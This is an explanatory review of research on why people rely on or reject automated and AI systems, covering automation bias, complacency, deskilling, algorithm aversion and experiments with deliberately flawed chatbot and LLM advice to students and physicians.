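# Why people rely on machines they cannot see into, and whether some computed results have no human explanation

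## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean when a machine gives the answer?

People act every day on answers from machines whose workings they cannot follow. A radiologist looks again at a patch of lung because a program marked it, and a bank turns down a loan because a score came out low. Psychologists and engineers study when people accept such answers and whether they notice the wrong ones. Philosophers and mathematicians ask what it would take to explain a computed answer, and whether every such answer has an explanation that a person could grasp. Both lines of research depend on the words trust, reliance and explanation, which researchers do not always use in the same way.

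### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

People trust a system when they expect it to serve their aims even though they cannot fully check it, and they rely on it when they act on its output. Recent reviews still start from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude tied to uncertainty and vulnerability. A person has little need for trust when they can quickly check the answer themselves, as with a simple sum on paper.

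Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. The attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they do not. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. A clerk may have to do so because an employer requires the scoring program. Trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

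*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI system, in a questionnaire, with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Most of what people will do with a system's answers therefore can't be predicted from a survey showing that they trust or distrust it.

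### Relying well and badly

Overreliance means following incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what happened in particular cases without giving the cause.

One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person does something inappropriate because the machine wrongly suggested it. For example, a doctor orders a biopsy of a harmless shadow that the program marked, without looking at the earlier scans. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when the doctor misses a visible tumour that the program left unmarked. An experiment that only counts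 how often people accept wrong suggestions will not detect errors of omission, because in those cases the machine made no suggestion.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. A patient who ignores a correct diagnosis from a program has under-relied on the program, but this is algorithm aversion only if the patient would have accepted the same diagnosis from a human doctor.

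One definition of appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) criticizes this definition for judging a decision by information that arrives afterwards. In its example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and accepts an answer from a machine that is right 99.999% of the time, but the answer turns out to be one of the machine's rare errors. By that definition, the reliance was inappropriate, although almost anyone would call it sensible. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever party is more likely to be right.

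The outcome definition suits experimenters, who know the correct answers and can count cases. A person making a decision can judge only the strategy. Under the outcome definition, overreliance can occur without any bias, because someone who sensibly accepts every answer from a very good machine will over-rely on the few occasions when it is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and either follows or overrides it. The person follows 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

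| | Machine right (80 cases) | Machine wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows | 72, ends right | 16, ends wrong |
| Person overrides | 8, ends wrong | 4, ends right |

The person finishes with 72 + 4 = 76 right answers. Accepting everything unread would have given 80.

The person in this example can tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, since they override 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Twelve random overrides would have corrected about 2.4 errors and spoiled about 9.6 right answers, for an expected score of 72.8. The person scores about three answers higher than that, but four lower than if they had never overridden the machine.

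On a yes-or-no question, overriding the machine flips its answer, which gains one point if the answer was wrong and loses one if it was right. Overriding therefore improves the score only when more than half of the overrides correct errors, and here only 4 of 12 did. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this condition holds in general. They also show that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will, on average, never do better than the machine alone.

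The condition implies a standard for the person's judgement. Let *p* be the share of questions that the machine gets right, *w* the share of its wrong answers that the person overrides, and *r* the share of its right answers that the person overrides. If each question has two possible answers, overriding helps when (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than *pr*, or equivalently when *w*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a machine that is right 80% of the time, the person must override wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. For a machine that is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than nineteen times as high. A more accurate machine requires better judgement from the person because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. With more than two possible answers, overriding well is harder still, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace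 it with another wrong one.

A final score is weak evidence of how someone relied on the machine. Another person could reach 76 by following only 56 answers, all of them right, and overriding the other 44, which include all 20 errors and 24 good answers. That person never over-relies on the machine but badly under-relies on it. In small samples, a good score may also be luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a machine gets seven of ten cases right, a person who follows seven of its answers at random has about an 18% chance of beating it.

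The table also doesn't show what the person would have answered alone. In some of those 72 correct agreements, the person might have been right without the machine. For this reason, most experiments ask for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards, as 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Researchers can then look at the cases where the advice could have made a difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts correct AI reliance when a person starts out wrong, receives right advice and switches, and correct self-reliance when a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and keeps their answer. However, many real decisions include no independent first answer, and people who have just committed themselves to a guess may be reluctant to change it.

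### Three questions that one word covers

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that definitions of explanation vary by field. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work in philosophy and the social sciences, gives a serviceable definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller notes that people want these answers to be contrastive and selective. Contrastive answers explain why one thing happened instead of another, which is usually what the person asking wants to know. Selective answers give only some of the causes. For example, most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest without tracing its full causal history back to the Big Bang.

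When a machine gives the answer, "why?" can mean at least three things. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a system's output is that a woman named Lucie is high risk. We assume here that the risk is that she will not repay a loan.

Someone may want to know what in the machine produced this output. The answer will concern inputs and internal steps. Perhaps Lucie's postcode pushed the score up, for example. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks look for this kind of answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes their aim as finding the structures and regularities inside a network that cause its predictions.

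Someone may instead want to know why the output is true, or why Lucie will fail to repay. Perhaps her employer is about to close. The program may have had no information about her employer and used her postcode to reach the right answer. If Lucie would have repaid, this question has no answer because there is no failure to explain, but something in the machine still produced the output.

Or one may want to know why one should believe the output. A record of accurate predictions about similar borrowers would be a reason, and so would a look at Lucie's accounts, neither of which requires knowing the program's internal steps. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough. As Oh (2024) explains in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, internalists hold that a justified believer must be able to state their reasons, while externalists accept a belief that comes from a reliable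 process even if nobody can say how the process works. Lucie may want more than a track record, and *Making AI Intelligible* treats her as entitled to a justification of the claim about her.

People confuse these questions without noticing. Miller gives an imaginary dialogue with a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. When asked why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, the program replies that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six, and it highlights the legs it counted. This gives the user a reason to believe the label, which they can check by counting the legs themselves. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program replies that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training examples were labelled "spider", which is a fact about its training. Neither answer explains why spiders have eight legs, though a user could easily feel that they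 had learned some biology.

Knowing how a machine reached an answer can help people judge whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld mention a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung as the basis for its diagnosis. The highlight shows what produced the diagnosis and gives a good reason to doubt it. But an accurate account of the machine's steps is not necessarily evidence about the patient, so the link has to be shown in each case.

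### Opaque processes and the explanations people get

Many of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, starting with more or less arbitrary values and adjusting them over many examples to reduce errors. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on text. It answers in ordinary language, producing its reply one small piece at a time. The symbol for mass in a simple physics model stands for mass, but the individual weights of a large network, as Oh notes, do not map clearly onto anything in the world.

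A process is opaque when the person using its result cannot know all the steps or facts that bear on whether the result is right. A loan officer who receives a score from a network with millions of weights is using an opaque process, even if the bank publishes every weight. Opacity is relative to a person. A company may keep a short formula secret, which makes it opaque to customers but not to its staff. The harder case is a system that no one can understand even when they can inspect all of it.

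A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. If a program refuses every applicant whose income is below a fixed limit, and reports that it refused Lucie because her income was below the limit, its explanation is faithful. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the answer, to account for it or justify it. When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the reasons it then generates are a post-hoc explanation.

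The two terms are not opposites, since an account that comes afterwards may still be accurate, but nothing guarantees that it is. In Oh's notation, *f* is the real relation in the world, such as the one between people's circumstances and whether they repay; *h*\* is the function the network has learned; and *p*\* is a simpler function that an analyst fits to the network's behaviour to explain it. If *p*\* departs from *h*\*, the explanation misdescribes the machine. If *h*\* departs from *f*, the machine is wrong about the world, and even a perfect description of the machine will reproduce the mistake. Close agreement between *p*\* and *h*\* shows only that they give similar outputs, which they might compute in different ways.

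An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A pupil who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 may work through the multiplication on the board when a teacher asks for reasons. The working shows that the answer is correct, even though it doesn't describe how the pupil got it. Fok and Weld make the same point with a maze. If a program reports that a way out exists and draws a legal path to the exit, anyone can trace the path and confirm the answer without knowing how the program searched.

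This leaves two problems, which need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can address the first, which is how people treat the outputs of machines they cannot see into, what persuades them, and whether explanations help them catch errors. The second is whether some outputs cannot be explained to any human, however patient the listener and however good the tools. That calls for philosophy and mathematics as well as research on how neural networks work internally. The answer may also depend on whether "why?" means "why is this the result?" or "why believe it?", because people could have good reason to believe a result that nobody can explain.

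## How do people come to rely on automated systems, and when do they refuse?

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. The sea was calm and visibility was good. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

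In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage. About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change and steered by these estimates for about 33 and a half hours, while a light wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west.

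The receiver had chirped for one second when the signal failed, and from then on it displayed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant, but none of them noticed them. They had come to depend on a separate alarm, which sounded when the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's estimate. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. A second radio system, Loran-C, still gave the correct position. Two officers testified that they had compared the two systems, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked them.

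The display also affected how the officers interpreted what was outside the window. The chief officer expected to meet the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and an object appeared on the radar at the right time and in the right direction. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. On the next watch, lookouts reported high red lights, which are not normally visible from the lanes. The second officer, now in charge, acknowledged the report but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he assumed the radar had missed it. When a lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again took no action.

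The NTSB named the officers' overreliance as a probable cause, alongside inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. It also suggested that the officers had stopped using two independent sources of position because the GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes and lead them to turn to training or new procedures when the problem lies elsewhere. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

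### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information people use to judge a machine into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. The ship's officers knew the GPS's purpose and its long record of good performance. But they understood its process poorly, since they apparently did not realize that the alarm compared two estimates made from the same inputs.

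When people lack one kind of information about a program, they infer it from another. If the program has been right many times, they infer that its method is sound, and if they know what it was designed to do, they may expect it to do that well. Users of an opaque system have to infer most of its process this way. These inferences are often reasonable, but a good record supports them only for conditions similar to those the record covers. For example, a receiver's three and a half years of accurate positions were evidence only of how it performed with a working antenna.

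People can trust a machine before they have seen how well it performs. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read what an automatic controller was for before they used it. They started with faith in the controller, and its dependability and predictability became important to them only later. Trust between people often develops in the opposite order, beginning with predictable behaviour and leading to faith in the other person's motives. A new user of a machine has no record to go on, but usually has a description of what it is supposed to do.

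After that, trust follows performance with a delay. Trust drops when a fault occurs and recovers gradually after the repair. Lee and Moray modelled this in the 1990s with an equation in which the effect of a fault fades exponentially. Suppose a fault lowers an operator's trust by 20 points out of 100, and a quarter of the remaining loss disappears with each hour of normal running. The loss is then 15 points after one hour, about 11 after two and about 1 after ten. According to Lee and See, the time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. Because of the delay, trust can be too high just after a machine gets worse and too low just after it improves.

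Reliance also affects what people can learn about a machine. An operator who uses an automatic pump controller sees how it performs and can come to trust it more, while an operator who works the pump by hand doesn't see this and has no reason to change their mind. Two people who start with slightly different opinions of the same machine can therefore end up with one using it all the time and the other never using it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may not fully recover after an unreliable machine improves.

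### Less checking as errors become rare

People who rely on a machine tend to check it less. Researchers call this complacency when people check so little that they miss failures they could have caught. In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In experiments that Lee and See cite, people detected almost all of a machine's failures when monitoring it was their only job, but fewer when they also had other tasks and the machine was highly reliable. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots, and then with rarer faults.

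The evidence that a trusting personality makes people miss failures in automated systems is weak. In one experiment, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

Some of the decline in checking is sensible. Suppose that a check takes one minute and always finds any error, and that a missed error wastes ten hours of work. Checking then saves time on average only if more than one output in 600 is wrong. If a machine improves from one error in 100 to one in 1,000, a person who stops checking saves time on average. This doesn't excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty, who could have read the second receiver in moments and risked losing the ship by not doing so.

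But the person doing this calculation does not know the error rate, so they estimate it from the errors they have noticed. Someone who checks less notices fewer errors, so their estimate falls, which seems to justify even less checking. A slow drift to the west does not interrupt this cycle the way an error that causes immediate and obvious harm does.

An experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 shows what people gain and lose from an imperfect aid. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simulated flying task, eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight sessions, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges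 were always right.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid's instruction contradicted the instruments. The students followed 3.92 of these wrong instructions on average, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

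Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. On average, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. Someone could judge the aid a success from the total, or dangerous from the 12 errors. Which matters more depends on how the harm from one missed event compares with the benefit of several small improvements.

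On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 82% when it prompted them correctly about 94% of the time. They still made errors by relying on it. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had left the monitoring to the aid without being convinced it was good at it.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested some remedies on 144 students. Three made no significant difference to either kind of error: adding a second crew member, telling participants they must verify the aid's advice, and showing the word "Verify" next to it on the screen. Teaching participants about the two kinds of error helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unprompted events. This may be because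 being taught about bad advice reminds people to look at the gauges when advice appears, but not when the aid is silent.

A more promising remedy is to give people some of the work back. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants became substantially better at detecting the automation's failures after taking over a monitoring task from it for ten minutes. These laboratory results come mostly from short sessions with far more faults than a good commercial system would produce, so they are not a reliable guide to the exact rates on a ship or in a hospital.

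### Losing the skill to take over

Checking is of little use if the person who finds an error cannot do the job properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators that it was meant to remove. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who watches the machine and is expected to take over when it fails.

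Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator uses few actions to move a plant's output quickly and smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots, overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now be inexperienced at running it. Inner Airmanship's blog post *isnt it ironic dont you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's point that something has probably gone wrong with the process when a person has to take over. The operator then has to take unusual actions, which require more skill than normal running.

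An operator's loss of skill can remain hidden for a long time, because while the machine works, the output is good and nobody sees what the operator could do alone. Researchers have to take the machine away to detect the loss.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' unaided examinations before and after they gained access to an automated aid. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced a program that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors continued to perform some examinations without it. In unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the program arrived and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) in the three months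 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

If the program caused the drop, about six in every hundred patients examined without it left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found before the program was introduced. The study cannot establish that the program was the cause, because doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without it over the same period. Other changes, such as busier clinics or a different mix of patients, could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not adjust for everything. The doctors were all experienced, which makes the result more worrying if it is right, but there were only 19 of them, so a few individuals could have affected it.

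It is also unclear whether the doctors would have lost skill or attention. They may have become worse at recognizing adenomas, or they may have got used to waiting for the program's marks and searched the screen less actively when there were none, which is closer to complacency. This matters because a change in attention might be reversed quickly, while a lost skill needs practice. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill they have used for years, so a change in attention is at least as plausible. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to periods with and without the program, and then tested all of them unaided, could separate the program's effect from other changes.

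### When people refuse

People also reject machines that would have helped them. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They link refusal to the machine's faults, but a fault's predictability can matter more than its size. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to compensate for the constant one. People also keep more trust in a machine that starts out reliable and gets worse than in one that starts out unreliable and improves. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%, which suggests that there is no general threshold.

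People also compare the machine with themselves. Lee and See report that drivers lost more trust in an imperfect navigation aid after it made errors in a city they knew. That is reasonable when the driver does know better. But in another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did.

The best-known evidence of refusal comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In several of its experiments, participants had to forecast how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts and was more accurate on average. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the model or on a human forecaster. Some first watched the model make forecasts and learned how each one turned out. They were less likely to choose the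 model than participants who had seen nothing, even if they had watched it outperform the human.

The model made smaller errors than the human forecasters, but participants lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. One explanation is that they expected a machine to be perfect. Lee and See had already described a similar effect, in which people who expected an automated aid to be perfect stopped using it once they found it was not. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

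Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 160 pounds, is advised that the answer is 180 and settles on 170 has moved 10 of the 20 pounds, so their weight on advice is 0.5. In one such experiment, participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice they thought came from an algorithm and 0.30 to the same advice when they thought it came from other people.

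The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the 2019 experiments did not see the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice, and people in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model's forecasts also tended to choose it. Seeing the model err drove people away. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, instead of another person's. It also weakened among people with expertise. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave less weight than laypeople to advice from any source, which reduced their accuracy.

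Even with a weight of 0.45 on the advice, people's final estimates stay closer to their own first guess than to the advice. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still make too little use of it.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and did not think the task required attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a human. For example, people were comfortable with AI that detects fraud but resisted it in therapy and job interviews. People therefore have no general aversion to algorithms or general preference for them, and a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

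Both conditions concern people's beliefs, which may be mistaken. A patient may reject a program's accurate diagnosis because they feel their case is unusual, even if the program used more facts about them than a doctor would. These beliefs can also change as machines improve, so preferences measured with older systems may not hold for current ones.

Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in a simulated military task, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little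 knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Because the study compared different people at one time, it doesn't show that individuals move from refusal to overreliance and then to better judgement as they learn.

People can also follow only some of a machine's advice, for bad reasons. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) defines selective adherence as following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone when it matched stereotypes about that person's ethnic group. They did this whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the machine was not the source of the bias.

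A further experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants did not show the same pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold where there has been no such scandal. Selective adherence is hard to detect from an overall rate of reliance, because someone who accepts half of a program's recommendations may be judging each case on its merits or accepting only those that match their prejudices.

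## How often do people follow a machine when it is wrong?

Researchers measure how often people accept a machine's wrong answers by planting errors in its advice. The students in Skitka's flying experiment followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. More recent experiments use chatbots, which can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

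*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants had a chatbot next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot and write any answer.

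In Study 1, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Access to it raised that score to 71.0% when it was set to be right and lowered it to 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including the questions on which people never opened it.

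The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's harm. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of by themselves, and people without it got more than half of the questions wrong. Many of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. The 14-point fall is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people answered about 51% of the questions correctly on average, slightly better than those without one.

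Study 2 added a 30-second limit on each question for about half of its 485 participants. On a question without the chatbot, 32.6% of people with the limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of those without it. The limit also lowered accuracy on questions with the chatbot, but people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

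In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers. Because the same people received both the pay and the feedback, we can't tell which made the difference. The feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. Ordinary users rarely find that out so quickly.

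| Share of questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved accuracy in every condition, including on questions without the chatbot. But wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy by about 19 points among people with pay and feedback, and by about 12 among the others. People with pay and feedback caught more of the chatbot's errors, but their accuracy had further to fall because they got more questions right without it. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because each person in Study 3 answered only one question without the chatbot.

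People with the chatbot were also more confident. In Study 1, their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, people rated their confidence after every answer, and their ratings did not differ significantly between questions where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong. Overall, people were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt sure, but their confidence was little help in telling when the chatbot had misled them.

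Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored well on a short reasoning test, were less likely to follow them. But participants filled out the trust questionnaire after answering the questions, so some may have reported more trust because they had just found the chatbot useful.

### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything to automation bias?

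Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They also see surrender as broader than the particular errors called automation bias, describing it as a dependence in which people stop reasoning for themselves.

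This is a sensible distinction between states of mind, but Shaw and Nave's way of counting cases does not capture it. When a participant opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. By this count, 73.2% of cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the answer unread. Someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and worked out the sum alone counts as offloading. The cases they counted as surrender are errors of commission, which automation bias already covers.

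Counts of errors miss people who copy a right answer without thinking, but the new term includes them, because they have also surrendered. Researchers could look for this by asking people to justify their answers once they no longer have the chatbot. Without such evidence, "automation bias" describes these results equally well.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to give an answer, but in real life people can often admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that gave 3,132 people that option. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

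In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1% when people were not paid for accuracy. Across the experiments without such payment, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

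Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Compared with unpaid participants who had AI, they asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

The experiments show that having an answer available strongly affects people, but not that people were unreasonable to use it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots right about most facts has a reason to expect a right answer about a film, and under these payments answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

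### Doctors and flawed advice

Professionals can check a machine's advice against their own knowledge. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

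Three other physicians, who did not know which group was which, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 73.3% for physicians who received flawed recommendations and 84.9% for those who received the original ones. The raw gap is 11.6 points, and the adjusted gap is 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

An adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects, such as experience. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 people in each, one group can easily end up with stronger doctors. Here the adjustment widened the gap, which suggests that the doctors who received flawed advice started with a slight advantage.

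The average probably understates the effect of a flawed recommendation. Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the flawed cases was about 23 points. Also, about 30% of the participants never consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have with no advice. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping the other group. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, accuracy was about 40 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, but a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by only 14 points compared with no chatbot. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 physicians trained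 in AI.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced much larger gaps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

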